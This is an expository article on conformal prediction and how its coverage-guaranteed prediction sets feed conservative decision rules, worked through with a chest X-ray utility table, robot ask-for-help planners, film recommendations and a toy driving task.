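# Conformal prediction sets as calibrated inputs to conservative decisions

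## Conformal prediction and the decisions it informs

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that replaces a model's single guess with a set of possible outcomes, called a prediction set. The user picks a rate, such as 90% or 95%, and the method sizes the set so that it contains the true outcome at least that often. It works with any predictive model, however accurate, and assumes nothing about the shape of the data's distribution. It requires only that the data be exchangeable, which means roughly that the new case could have been one of the old ones. Researchers have applied the method in medicine, power systems, robotics and other fields where a wrong prediction can lead to a damaging action, and a growing number of papers study how cautious an action such a set can justify.

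*Decision Theoretic Foundations for Conformal Prediction* (Kiyani, Pappas and colleagues, 2025) describes a doctor who chooses among four actions using a patient's chest X-ray and a model that reads such images. The X-rays come from a public database and fall into four categories: normal lungs, pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity (a hazy area on the image). Each action has a utility, a number for how good the result is, which depends on the patient's true condition.

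| Action | Worst value | Normal | Pneumonia | COVID-19 | Lung opacity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Antibiotics | 2 | 2 | 10 | 3 | 4 |
| Quarantine | 2 | 2 | 3 | 10 | 4 |
| Additional testing | 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 | 10 |

Suppose the model gives this patient a 70% probability of pneumonia, 20% of COVID-19, 6% of lung opacity and 4% of normal lungs. A doctor who trusts the top diagnosis prescribes antibiotics, worth 10 if the patient has pneumonia but only 3 if it is COVID-19. A doctor who rules nothing out orders additional testing, because its worst value, 4, is higher than the worst value of any other action. But that doctor orders testing for everybody, including a patient whose lungs are plainly normal and who should go home. The X-ray is useful only if it lets the doctor rule out some diagnoses. The safety margin is how improbable a diagnosis must be before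 the doctor stops planning for it, and it is not obvious whether that should be 10%, 1% or something else.

Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, warn that a classifier's output probabilities may be badly overfit, so a diagnosis the model puts at 4% could turn out to be correct far more often than that. Conformal prediction sets its cut-off by checking how the model performed on cases whose outcomes are already known.

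### From a trained model to a prediction set

Conformal prediction grew out of work at Royal Holloway, University of London, in the late 1990s. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998, online since 2013) modified the support vector machine, then a popular classifier, so that each prediction came with a measure of the evidence for it. Vovk, Gammerman and their students developed the idea into a general framework over the next few years (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction*, 2024). The original procedure refits the model for every candidate outcome. Most users now choose split conformal prediction, a version from 2002 that fits the model only once.

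1. Train a model on one batch of data, then leave it alone.
2. Set aside n further cases with known outcomes, the calibration data, which the model has never seen.
3. Choose a nonconformity score, a number saying how badly an outcome fits the model's prediction for a case. For a classifier, one minus the probability that the model gives the outcome will do.
4. Compute the score of the true outcome in each calibration case, and sort the n scores from smallest to largest.
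5. Choose the miscoverage level α, the tolerated probability that the true outcome falls outside the set. The threshold is the ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉-th smallest score, where the brackets mean rounding up.
6. For a new case, put into the prediction set every outcome whose score is at or below the threshold.

With 19 calibration X-rays and α = 0.1, (19+1) × 0.9 = 18, so the threshold is the 18th smallest score, which is the second largest. If that score is 0.85, the model gave the true condition a probability of only 15% in its second-worst calibration case. The prediction set for a new patient then contains every condition to which the model gives at least 15%. For the patient above, those are pneumonia and COVID-19. A patient to whom the model assigns a 93% probability of normal lungs gets a set containing only "normal". If the model had done better on the 19 cases, with an 18th score of 0.4, the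 cut-off would have been 60% and the first patient's set would have contained only pneumonia. With a much worse score of 0.97, that set would have contained all four conditions.

For a numerical outcome, such as days in hospital, the usual score is the absolute error of the prediction. If the 18th smallest error is 2.5 days, the prediction set is the model's estimate plus or minus 2.5 days. Every patient then gets an interval of the same width, which is too wide for easy cases and too narrow for hard ones. Dividing each error by an estimate of the noise in similar cases lets the width vary between patients.

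Prediction sets keep their coverage even when the model is poor, but they become less useful. Angelopoulos and Bates point out that if the scores were pure noise, each set would be a random sample of the possible labels, large enough to contain the right one at the required rate.

### Why the set contains the truth often enough

The calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable when their joint distribution stays the same under any reordering. Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are patient files drawn without replacement from one cabinet, even though each draw affects the next.

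The coverage guarantee follows from how the scores rank. The cases are exchangeable, and so are their scores, because the model was trained on other data and the same formula scores every case. The example has 19 calibration scores and one score for the new patient's true condition. *Adaptive Conformal Prediction for Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) describes the new case as having "no special status" among the calibration data. The new score is unknown, but if no two scores are equal, it is equally likely to fall in any of the 20 positions when they are ranked from lowest to highest. The set contains the true condition if the new score is in positions 1 to 18, which are below the threshold, but not if it is in position 19 or 20. The probability of coverage is therefore 18/20, or exactly 90%.

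Without ties, coverage is ⌈(n+1)(1−α)⌉/(n+1), which is never below 1−α and never more than 1/(n+1) above it. Ties can only raise coverage. The formula uses n+1 because it counts the new case along with the n calibration cases. With ten calibration cases and a 90% target, it selects the 10th smallest score, which gives coverage of 10/11, about 91%. The 9th smallest score would give coverage of only 9/11, about 82%, even though nine is 90% of the ten calibration cases.

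By the same arithmetic, a wide margin requires more calibration cases. The required rank exceeds the number of calibration cases unless there are at least 99 of them at α = 0.01, or 999 at α = 0.001. With fewer, the threshold is infinite and the set contains every outcome, so the guarantee holds trivially and the doctor can't rule anything out.

The rank argument guarantees marginal coverage, which is the probability that the set contains the true outcome, averaged over cases and over draws of the calibration data. *Design-based conformal prediction* (2023) stresses that this probability is not conditional on the calibration cases at hand or on the new case. A hospital, though, calibrates once and uses the result for all its future patients. For independent cases without ties, Angelopoulos and colleagues give the distribution of a single calibration set's coverage over those patients as a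 Beta distribution with parameters (1−α)(n+1) and α(n+1), here 18 and 2. The mean is 90%, but the standard deviation is between six and seven percentage points, and about one calibration set in twelve gives coverage under 80%. With 999 cases the standard deviation falls to about one point. *Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (2025) shows that the spread is still large with 100 cases, and proposes a stricter threshold that keeps coverage above a chosen minimum with high confidence.

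The doctor must also choose α before looking at the data. A doctor who raises α until COVID-19 drops out of an inconveniently large set no longer has the coverage that the final α suggests. *Adaptive Coverage Policies in Conformal Prediction* (2025) compares this to p-hacking, which means trying one analysis after another until something looks significant. The coverage guarantee also depends on exchangeability, which a change of population can break. In *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026), prediction sets for kidney disease with a 90% target covered fewer than 30% of the patients in a second cohort.

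### What different decision-makers need from a prediction

In decision theory, an agent chooses an action before seeing the outcome, which in the doctor's problem is the patient's true condition. Utility measures how good an action is for a given outcome, and loss is the negative of utility, so lower loss is better. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to whatever the agent observes, such as an X-ray, a list of probabilities or a prediction set. A decision is conservative when the agent accepts lower average utility in exchange for protection against bad results.

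An agent that does not want such protection maximizes expected utility, the average utility over outcomes weighted by their probabilities. The right input for this agent is a calibrated forecast, a set of probabilities that match observed frequencies. For example, among all patients who receive the forecast "70% pneumonia, 20% COVID-19, 6% lung opacity, 4% normal", 70% have pneumonia, 20% have COVID-19, and so on. ("Calibration" means something different here than in "calibration data".) *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification* (Simeone, 2026) explains why such a forecast suffices. Among patients who receive the same forecast, the true average utility of each action equals the expected utility that the agent computes from the forecast. The action with the highest computed utility therefore also has the highest true average utility, and no other policy based on the forecast alone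 does better on average.

Calibration guarantees little more than that. For example, a model that gives every patient the overall frequencies of the four conditions as their probabilities is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help distinguish one patient from another.

For the patient in the example, antibiotics have an expected utility of 7.92 and additional testing 7.26, so an expected-utility maximizer prescribes antibiotics. An agent who guards against the worst outcome in the prediction set orders the tests instead, because their utility is at least 7 under either diagnosis. The two agents' choices can differ more than this. If the only possible diagnoses are normal lungs and COVID-19, doing nothing has the highest expected utility under the table's values once the probability of normal lungs exceeds 4/7, or about 57%. An expected-utility maximizer would therefore send home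 patients with a 40% chance of COVID-19.

Kiyani and colleagues saw something similar in an experiment with Inception-v3, an image network from 2015. Choosing by expected utility from calibrated probabilities gave the highest average utility of the methods they compared, but it took no action in over 60% of the COVID-19 cases. Their own method, which acts on prediction sets, brought that rate below 10% at α = 0.02 and lowered average utility by less than 5%. A current model would produce different percentages. The results differ because the two agents have different aims. A risk-averse agent, in their sense, cares about the utility level it reaches with probability at least 1−α. They prove that, for this aim, a well-designed prediction set is as good a basis for action as the full probability distribution.

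Prediction sets are also easy to confuse with confidence intervals for an average. Suppose hospital stays for pneumonia range from 2 to 20 days. With ten thousand records, a statistician can estimate the average stay to within a fraction of a day, and the confidence interval keeps shrinking as records accumulate. An administrator budgeting for a year of pneumonia patients can use that interval, but a doctor planning for one patient needs a range that covers individual stays. No amount of data will shrink that range to a point, because the next patient may still stay 2 days or 20. Confidence intervals and prediction sets share a weakness, which Jessica Hullman discusses in the blog post *When do we expect conformal prediction sets to be helpful?* Both guarantees describe the method over repeated use, while the person holding one particular interval wants to know about that interval. Hullman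 suspects that a prediction set misleads some readers more, because it looks like a statement about the individual case.

### From coverage to action

Whenever a prediction set contains the true outcome, an action's utility is at least its lowest utility over the set, so the coverage guarantee also applies to this lower bound. *Conformal Robustness in Prediction-Driven Decision-Making* (2026) states this principle for any decision that the agent makes before seeing the outcome. The doctor can therefore order tests for the first patient and count on a utility of at least 7, or send home the patient whose set contains only "normal" and count on at least 10. Over many patients and many draws of the calibration data, these lower bounds hold at least nine times in ten.

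The coverage guarantee limits how often prediction sets miss the true label, but not how much harm a miss can do. If the patient whose set contains only "normal" has COVID-19, the utility is 0, but a different utility table could make it −1000 without changing the coverage. Wang and Dobriban (2026) note in *Optimal Decision-Making Based on Prediction Sets* that coverage alone does not specify how to act, and that the loss when a set misses the true label can be orders of magnitude larger than the loss for any label in the set. Coverage of 90% over all patients also does not guarantee 90% among the patients whom a mistake would hurt most. The doctor is responsible for what happens to patients, which coverage does not measure. This leaves the question of which actions a coverage level justifies.

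## Choosing an action from a prediction set

If a prediction set contains a single outcome, the agent can act as though that outcome were certain. If it contains several, the agent needs a way to choose among actions that each suit only some of them.

### Acting on one option and asking about several

The simplest solution is to ask somebody. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) built this into robots that take instructions in ordinary language and plan their next step with a large language model. In their example, a person tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. A metal bowl can damage the microwave or start a fire, and language models of that time often gave an answer with high confidence whether or not the instruction supported it.

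The language model first writes four possible next steps, and the software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here". The model then answers a multiple-choice question about which option is right, and the probability it gives to each letter counts as its confidence in that option. The rest is ordinary split conformal prediction, except that the set contains actions instead of outcomes. The researchers labelled the right option in 400 calibration scenarios. If a new prediction set contains only one option, the robot carries it out. Otherwise the robot shows the options to a person, who picks the right one or, if it is missing, stops the robot.

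As long as the person answers correctly, the robot fails only when the set omits the right option, so coverage of 1−α gives a task completion rate of at least 1−α. Ren and colleagues tightened the threshold so that this rate holds for 99% of possible calibration sets, not just on average. In tasks with several steps, what the robot sees at each step depends on what it did before, so the steps are not exchangeable. The researchers therefore calibrated on whole tasks, scoring each one by the model's lowest confidence in the right option at any step. Their robots needed 10–24% less human help than robots using the baseline methods.

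Later planners, such as the one in *CoFineLLM* (2025), build their sets by the same procedure. But the completion guarantee assumes that the robot can physically do whatever it decides to do. *When to Act, Ask, or Learn* (Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy, 2026) drops that assumption. The robot generates several candidate motions, predicts the result of each and describes that result in words. A vision-language model, which handles both images and text, then judges which result fits the instruction, with "none of the above" as an extra option. The robot executes a motion if it is the only option in the set, and asks a question if there are several. If the set contains only "none of the above", the robot asks a person to take over and learns from the correction. In ambiguous situations, this method performed 30% better than earlier methods without calibration.

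Every question takes somebody's time, and the number of questions depends on how often the set contains more than one option. Designers of conformal methods usually try to keep the average set size small, which is a different aim from keeping the number of questions low. For example, two sets of sizes 1 and 5 have the same average size as two sets of size 3, but they lead to one question instead of two. *Singleton-Optimized Conformal Prediction* (2025) introduces a nonconformity score that balances the two aims, so that more sets contain exactly one label.

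The ask-for-help rule does not account for the stakes. The robot asks the same question whether the second bowl is metal or just a different colour. It also acts on a set with one option even if the excluded alternative would have caused a serious kitchen fire. The agent needs utilities to take these differences into account.

### Guarding against the worst outcome in the set

Under the max-min rule, the agent finds each action's worst utility over the prediction set and chooses the action whose worst utility is highest. The doctor used this rule when ordering tests for the X-ray patient whose set contained pneumonia and COVID-19.

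With the doctor's utility table, the max-min rule amounts to the ask-for-help rule. A set with one diagnosis leads to the best action for that diagnosis, and any larger set leads to testing, because testing is tolerable for all four conditions while each of the other actions is poor for several. The two rules differ in another experiment by Kiyani and colleagues, on film recommendations. Recommending a film that the user would rate y out of 5 has utility y − 3, and not recommending it has utility 0. If the set contains only the ratings 4 and 5, the max-min rule recommends the film, since the lowest possible utility is +1. If the set contains only 1 and 2, it does not. A system following the ask-for-help rule would ask in both cases, although the answer could not change the best action.

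Max-min is only one way to use a set. Suppose a patient's set contains normal lungs and pneumonia. A max-min doctor orders tests, because their utility is at least 4 under either diagnosis. A doctor who treats the two diagnoses as equally likely prescribes antibiotics, which have an average utility of 6, compared with 5.5 for tests. If normal lungs are four times as common as pneumonia among such patients, doing nothing has the highest average utility, 8. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making*, point out that a set doesn't indicate which of its members are more credible. They conclude that nobody can name a single best procedure for a risk-neutral agent who uses prediction sets.

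Kiyani and colleagues give a definite answer for a risk-averse agent that judges an action by its value at risk, the highest utility that the action reaches with probability at least 1−α. In the example of the patient, we assume for now that the probabilities are correct: 70% for pneumonia, 20% for COVID-19, 6% for lung opacity and 4% for normal lungs.

| Action | Average utility | Value at risk, α = 0.1 | Value at risk, α = 0.3 |
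|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Antibiotics | 7.92 | 3 | 10 |
| Quarantine | 4.42 | 3 | 3 |
| Additional testing | 7.26 | 7 | 7 |

At α = 0.1 the doctor has to plan for COVID-19 and orders tests. At α = 0.3 the doctor may consider only pneumonia, and antibiotics are the best choice, with a value at risk of 10. That figure does not depend on what happens to the other 30% of such patients.

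In practice the doctor does not know the correct probabilities for an individual patient, so Kiyani and colleagues use a guarantee that holds on average over patients, as conformal prediction does. The doctor chooses a policy and a utility certificate, which is a utility level that may differ from patient to patient. The realized utility must reach the certificate with probability at least 1−α over all patients. Among the pairs that satisfy this, the doctor wants the one with the highest average certificate.

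Suppose the doctor sees only the prediction sets and knows nothing about the patients except that the sets have coverage of at least 1−α. Many populations are compatible with that. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, for α below 0.5, the max-min rule is the policy with the best result in the least favourable of these populations.

The proof first shows that no policy can guarantee more than the max-min value for the least favourable set. Consider a doctor who prescribes antibiotics whenever the set contains pneumonia and COVID-19. In one compatible population, every patient has such a set and has COVID-19. The coverage condition holds because the sets always contain the truth, but the doctor gets a utility of 3 each time. The same construction works against any policy and any set. The proof then shows that the max-min policy achieves this limit. Coverage implies that, in every compatible population,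 the max-min action's utility is no lower than its worst value over the set at least 1−α of the time.

The least favourable population in this proof is strange because it consists of copies of a single patient. The theorem therefore supports max-min for a doctor who has nothing but the sets. A doctor who knows from past records that most patients with this set turn out to have pneumonia has information that the theorem leaves out.

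### Designing the set for the decision

The minimax theorem assumes the prediction sets are already given. In their other main result, which has a short proof, Kiyani and colleagues show that a risk-averse agent loses nothing by acting on well-designed sets instead of the full probability distribution.

For any policy with a valid certificate, each patient's prediction set can be defined as the conditions under which the chosen action's utility is at least the certificate. The true condition is in this set exactly when the certificate holds, so the sets have coverage of at least 1−α. The chosen action's worst utility over the set is at least the certificate, so the max-min rule does at least as well. Conversely, any family of sets with valid coverage gives a policy, which takes the max-min action, and a valid certificate, which is that action's worst utility over the set. The best policy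 and the best family of sets therefore reach the same average certificate. Simeone gives a compact version of the argument for a single observation.

The sets in this proof depend on the utilities. A hospital that builds its sets from the model's probabilities alone gets valid certificates, but they may be much lower than they could be. A second doctor who weighs the harms differently would need different sets. Suitably calibrated probabilities can serve many expected-utility maximizers at once, but Kiyani and colleagues leave open whether anything similar is possible for risk-averse agents.

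An ordinary prediction set contains the outcomes with the highest predicted probabilities, whereas the best set for a risk-averse agent contains the outcomes for which one particular action has at least a certain utility. For the patient in the table and 90% coverage, that action is testing and the utility level is 7. The set consists of pneumonia, COVID-19 and lung opacity, even though the first two already have a combined probability of 90%. Including lung opacity does not lower the utility level, because testing has a utility of 10 for a patient who has it. The best sets also need not shrink steadily as α grows. A condition that is missing from the set at one α can be present at a larger one, because the best action has changed.

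A second peculiarity comes from averaging over patients. Suppose that half of the patients resemble the one in the table, that the other half have a 93% probability of normal lungs, and that α = 0.2. If the doctor had to keep 80% coverage for every patient, the first group would get tests, with a certificate of 7, and the second would go home with a certificate of 10. But because coverage only has to be 80% on average, the doctor can give the first group antibiotics and send the second home, both with the highest possible certificate, 10. The certificate holds for 70% of the first group and 93% of the second. The average is 81.5%, so the plan is valid even though it fails for 30% of the first group. A guarantee for each action separately would rule this plan out, since the certificate for antibiotics would hold only 70% of the time.

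Kiyani and colleagues' algorithm, Risk-Averse Calibration, applies this design to a trained model and calibration data.

1. Treat the model's probabilities for a patient as correct. For each possible coverage level, find the action that reaches the highest utility with that probability, and note the utility.
2. Fix a price for coverage, one number that applies to all patients. For each patient, choose the coverage level at which the utility plus the price times the coverage is highest.
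3. Put into the patient's set every condition for which the chosen action reaches the noted utility.
4. For a new patient, try each condition in turn as the true diagnosis. Add the patient with that diagnosis to the n calibration cases, and find the lowest price at which the sets contain the true condition in at least a fraction 1−α of the n+1 cases.
5. Keep the condition if the patient's set at that price contains it. Then apply the max-min rule to the conditions that remain.

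As the price rises, the algorithm adds coverage first for the patients whose certificates fall least per percentage point of coverage gained. For the patient in the table, moving from antibiotics to tests lowers the certificate by 3 and raises coverage from 70% to 96%, which is worthwhile once the price exceeds about 11.5. For a patient with a 93% probability of normal lungs, moving from no action to tests lowers the certificate by 6 and raises coverage by only seven percentage points, which is worthwhile only once the price exceeds about 86.

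When step 4 reaches the new patient's true condition, the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases and the same price applies to all of them. The new case therefore has the same chance of coverage as any other, at least 1−α. This holds however bad the model is, but the certificates are close to the best possible only if the model's probabilities are close to the true ones.

Calling the result "optimal" depends on several other assumptions. The utilities have to be right, but Kiyani and colleagues drafted the table for the X-ray task with ChatGPT as a proof of concept, and they say that a real application would need a more careful one that reflects everybody's interests. The patient's condition must also not depend on what the doctor does, which is reasonable for a diagnosis but much less so for an agent whose actions affect the situations it faces later. Most importantly, the agent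 must care only about value at risk, even though a certificate, like coverage, doesn't limit how bad the failures are. Simeone suggests also looking at the average utility over the worst α fraction of cases, which is called conditional value at risk in finance.

### Counting the outcomes outside the set

Wang and Dobriban object to max-min on the same ground for an agent who minimizes expected loss. They ask which action that agent should take when it knows only the prediction set and its coverage.

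Imagine an opponent who sees the chosen action and then picks the probabilities of the outcomes, with the single restriction that the set must get at least 1−α. The opponent puts 1−α on the worst outcome inside the set and the remaining α on the worst outcome outside it. If nothing outside is worse than the worst outcome inside, the opponent puts everything inside. The highest expected loss that the opponent can bring about is therefore

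worst loss inside + α(worst loss outside − worst loss inside)₊

where the subscript plus means that a negative difference counts as zero. Wang and Dobriban's agent picks the action for which this quantity is smallest. If α were zero the second term would vanish, and the rule would be the same as max-min.

They tried the rule on the X-ray task with two loss matrices. In the original, each loss is 10 minus the utility in Kiyani and colleagues' table. The other multiplies the losses from serious mismatches, such as sending a pneumonia patient home, by ten. Where the two differ, the original loss comes before the slash.

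| True condition | No action | Antibiotics | Quarantine | Additional testing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | 8 | 8 | 6 |
| Pneumonia | 10 / 100 | 0 | 7 / 70 | 3 |
| COVID-19 | 10 / 100 | 7 / 70 | 0 | 2 |
| Lung opacity | 9 / 90 | 6 / 60 | 6 / 60 | 0 |

When a patient's prediction set at α = 0.05 contains only pneumonia, max-min leads to antibiotics under both matrices, because antibiotics have no loss if the patient has pneumonia. The expected-loss rule also depends on the other three conditions.

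| Action | Original: inside | Original: outside | Original: bound | Tenfold: inside | Tenfold: outside | Tenfold: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No action | 10 | 10 | 10 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Antibiotics | 0 | 8 | 0.4 | 0 | 70 | 3.5 |
| Quarantine | 7 | 8 | 7.05 | 70 | 60 | 70 |
| Additional testing | 3 | 6 | 3.15 | 3 | 6 | 3.15 |

Under the original matrix, the worst mistake with antibiotics is giving them to a healthy person, a loss of 8. Five percent of that is 0.4, far below the bound of 3.15 for testing, and both rules select antibiotics. Under the tenfold matrix, giving antibiotics to a patient with COVID-19 has a loss of 70. This raises the bound for antibiotics to 3.5, while the bound for testing stays at 3.15, so the expected-loss rule switches to testing.

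The α at which the doctor should switch from antibiotics to tests depends on the cost matrix. Under the tenfold matrix, the bound is 70α for antibiotics and 3 + 3α for tests, so the bound for tests is smaller once α exceeds 3/67, or about 0.045. Under the original matrix, α would have to exceed 0.6, which no cautious doctor would use. The same calculation under the tenfold matrix gives a switch from quarantine to tests at about 0.03 if the set contains only COVID-19, and from no action to tests at 0.06 if it contains only normal lungs. Sets with several diagnoses lead to tests anyway. So with α above 0.06, a doctor who follows this rule tests every patient, whatever the X-ray shows.

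A larger α thus has opposite effects under the two rules when the stakes are high. It shrinks the prediction sets, which leads a max-min agent to act more boldly. Wang and Dobriban's agent becomes more cautious, because more probability lies outside the set, where the opponent chooses the outcome. To make use of the predictions, this agent has to choose α small enough that α times the worst possible loss is comparable to what it loses by playing safe.

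The derivation also assumes more than conformal prediction guarantees. It requires the opponent to put probability at least 1−α on the set for each individual patient, which is conditional coverage. Ordinary prediction sets have only marginal coverage, and no method can guarantee conditional coverage for data as varied as images without further assumptions. If the sets that contain only pneumonia were right 85% of the time instead of 95%, the bound for antibiotics would be 10.5 instead of 3.5. Wang and Dobriban acknowledge that conditional coverage is an idealization. They use it to derive the rule, then apply the rule to sets with marginal coverage and test it experimentally. The 3.15 in the table is therefore not a guaranteed limit on this patient's expected loss.

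The rule can also be too cautious, because it assumes a worse mix of diagnoses than most hospitals see. Suppose a reliable forecast gives the patient a 96% probability of pneumonia, 2% of COVID-19, 1% of lung opacity and 1% of normal lungs. Under the tenfold matrix, the expected loss is 2.08 for antibiotics and 2.98 for tests, so antibiotics are the better choice. The expected-loss rule leads to tests because it allows for the whole 5% outside the set being COVID-19.

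Wang and Dobriban also present an algorithm, Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction, that designs sets for their rule. It follows the steps of Risk-Averse Calibration, including the single multiplier on coverage, but scores actions differently. For a coverage level t, it takes the loss that the model predicts an action will stay within with probability t, and the largest loss that the action can cause under any condition. It weights the first by t and the second by 1 − t, and picks the action with the smallest sum. The resulting sets have marginal coverage of at least 1−α under exchangeability. Wang and Dobriban don't prove how close the algorithm comes to the lowest achievable risk with finite data, and say that such a guarantee is hard to establish in general.

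### How the rules did on X-rays, films and roads

Kiyani and colleagues randomly split the X-ray database, using 70% of the images to train the network, 10% for calibration and 20% for testing. They compared Risk-Averse Calibration with two kinds of alternatives. One was to apply the max-min rule to prediction sets from three existing nonconformity scores, including one designed for max-min decisions. The other was to calibrate the model's probabilities and choose the action with the highest expected utility.

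All the methods that used prediction sets met their coverage targets. Among them, Risk-Averse Calibration had the highest average certificate at every α and the highest average utility. They all used the max-min rule, so this advantage came entirely from the design of the sets. Acting on calibrated forecasts was the only method with a higher average utility, but it left some COVID-19 patients untreated, as already mentioned.

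The film experiment used MovieLens, a public collection of film ratings, with 80% of the data for training and 10% each for calibration and testing. Acting on calibrated forecasts again had the highest average utility, but it often recommended films that the user had rated 1 or 2. Risk-Averse Calibration at α = 0.05 made 75% fewer of these bad recommendations, but its average utility was 15% lower. In the X-ray task, it lost less than 5% of the average utility, and the mistakes it reduced were much more serious.

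Wang and Dobriban repeated the X-ray experiment with the same kind of network and averaged the results over 20 random splits. They counted a critical mistake whenever a sick patient got no action, which is the worst action for every illness in both matrices.

| Method | Original matrix | Tenfold matrix |
|---|---|---|
| Acting on calibrated forecasts | Lowest average loss, many more critical mistakes | Low average loss |
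| Risk-Averse Calibration | Slightly lower average loss than Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction, more critical mistakes | Average loss rises sharply at larger α |
| Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction | Fewer critical mistakes than Risk-Averse Calibration | Average loss stable and close to that of calibrated forecasts, almost no critical mistakes |

They also applied both decision rules to the same ordinary conformal sets to separate the effect of the rule from that of the set. Under the original matrix the results were nearly identical. Under the tenfold matrix the expected-loss rule had lower losses from α = 0.05 upwards. These results fit the arithmetic above, in which the rules start to disagree at an α of 0.03 to 0.06 under the tenfold matrix and hardly disagree under the original one. The arithmetic also suggests that critical mistakes may be absent at larger α simply because a doctor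 who tests everybody never sends a sick patient home.

The other experiment is a toy version of driving. Each photograph from a public collection of road scenes has one of eight labels, depending on whether something blocks the road ahead, whether a vehicle is close on the left, and whether one is close on the right. An object detector from 2024 supplies the label probabilities. The agent can keep going, stop, turn left or turn right. The penalty is 60 for a collision and 3 for a turn, plus 2 if the turn was unnecessary. The penalty for stopping is 2 if the road is blocked and 6 if it is free.

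Suppose the set contains two possibilities, a clear road and an obstacle ahead, with nothing on either side in both cases. Keeping going could lead to a loss of 60. The loss is at most 6 for stopping and at most 5 for turning, so a max-min agent turns. But the set may have missed a car in the next lane, which would make the loss from turning as high as 65. The expected-loss rule bounds the expected loss from turning at 5 + 60α, so an agent who follows it stops instead once α exceeds 1/60, or about 0.017. In the experiment, the expected-loss rule did better than max-min on the same ordinary conformal sets once α reached 0.03. Risk-Optimal Conformal Prediction had an average loss no higher than any alternative's and led to fewer collisions than Risk-Averse Calibration, whose average loss began to rise at an α of about 0.03.

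Each team's method does best on the certificate or bound it was designed to optimize, so average loss and critical mistakes are fairer measures. Compared with these methods, a policy based on a calibrated forecast has a lower average loss but leaves more COVID-19 patients untreated. It is the best of the policies compared under the original loss matrix, which assigns a loss of 10 to leaving a COVID-19 patient untreated and 6 to testing a healthy person. Someone who finds that many untreated patients unacceptable could argue that the matrix is wrong and correct it. If the only possibilities are normal lungs and COVID-19, the tenfold matrix raises the probability of normal lungs at which an expected-loss minimizer sends the patient home from 57% to 94%. Realistic losses therefore make an expected-loss minimizer cautious even without a prediction set.

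But this reply requires trustworthy probabilities in the range where mistakes do serious harm. If the threshold is 94% and a model reports 95% when the true figure is 85%, patients go home without tests they should have had. Hullman and colleagues point out that the data needed for full calibration grow exponentially with the number of possible outcomes. Split conformal prediction only has to estimate one threshold, and a few hundred cases are enough to do that reasonably well, but it gives the agent a much weaker statement.

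## What average coverage leaves open about harm

The coverage guarantee limits only the share of all cases in which the prediction set misses the true outcome. A doctor who wants to limit harm also needs to know how much harm a miss can do, which patients and treatments the misses affect, and whether the hospital's calibration data happened to be typical.

### How much a miss can cost

Coverage does limit the average loss if there is a largest possible loss. Suppose every loss lies between 0 and a loss bound B. If the prediction set contains the true outcome, the loss is at most the worst loss that the chosen action can have over the set. If the set misses the true outcome, the loss is at most B. In both cases

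loss ≤ worst loss inside the set + B × (1 for a miss, 0 otherwise).

Averaging both sides over cases and draws of the calibration data replaces the bracket with the probability of a miss, which is at most α:

expected loss ≤ expected worst loss inside the set + αB.

This bound applies to the average loss over all patients, so marginal coverage is enough, whereas Wang and Dobriban's similar-looking bound applies to an individual patient and requires conditional coverage. Coverage alone can't give a tighter limit, because if the chosen action is harmless for every outcome in the set and every miss causes a loss of B, the expected loss is exactly B times the miss rate.

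Under the tenfold loss matrix from the X-ray task, B is 100, so at α = 0.05 misses can add up to 5 to the average loss. A doctor who ignores the X-rays and tests everybody never has a loss above 6. The bound therefore shows an advantage over testing everybody only if the average worst loss inside the set is below 1. A max-min doctor's worst loss is 0 when the set contains one diagnosis and at least 2 when it contains more, so the average can be below 1 only if more than half of the patients have a set with one diagnosis.

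The bound becomes useless when B is very large. If one mistake could cause a loss of 1,000,000, the bound at α = 0.05 allows an average loss of 50,000 per patient, even if the chosen action is harmless whenever the set contains the true outcome. Reducing αB to 1 requires an α of one in a million, and split conformal prediction then needs at least 999,999 calibration cases before it can exclude any outcome.

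### Misses that do no harm

A set can also miss the true diagnosis without causing harm. Suppose a patient's set contains normal lungs and pneumonia, and the max-min doctor orders tests, with a utility certificate of 4. If the patient has COVID-19, the set is wrong, but the tests have a utility of 8, so the certificate still holds. If sets miss 5% of the time and the certificate holds in three in five of those misses, it fails for only 2% of patients.

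Sometimes the doctor can correct a mistake. Hullman discusses Ben Recht's argument that the correctness of a prediction band hardly matters if a decision-maker has several chances to correct a bad action. A patient who wrongly gets antibiotics for COVID-19 may come back two days later and get the right treatment, so the loss is a two-day delay. One of Hullman's readers objected that many medical decisions leave little room for correction, and that the later options are usually worse than the original ones. The loss table should therefore reflect what happens after any realistic correction.

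Harm can also occur when the set contains the true diagnosis. For example, a healthy patient whose set contains all four diagnoses gets unnecessary tests, with a loss of 6.

### Misses concentrated in a few cases

Under the tenfold matrix, a miss causes a loss of at most 6 if the doctor has ordered tests, but up to 100 if the doctor has sent the patient home. The harm therefore depends heavily on which patients the misses affect, and marginal coverage does not determine this.

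A hospital can meet a 95% coverage target even if every quarantine it orders is a mistake. Suppose it sees 10,000 patients and quarantines the 300 whose prediction sets contain only COVID-19, but none of the 300 has COVID-19. Among the other 9,700 patients, the sets miss the true condition 2% of the time, or 194 times. That makes 494 misses in total, so overall coverage is 95.06%.

A group that makes up a fraction p of all cases can have a miss rate as high as α/p. With α = 0.05, coverage can be as low as 50% in a group that makes up 10% of patients, and zero in any group of 5% or less. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor whose statements are right for 95% of patients overall but never for patients under 25. *Conditional validity of inductive conformal predictors* (Vovk, 2012) describes a hypothetical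 method that errs for 10% of men and no women, and notes that both could object to calling its error rate 5%.

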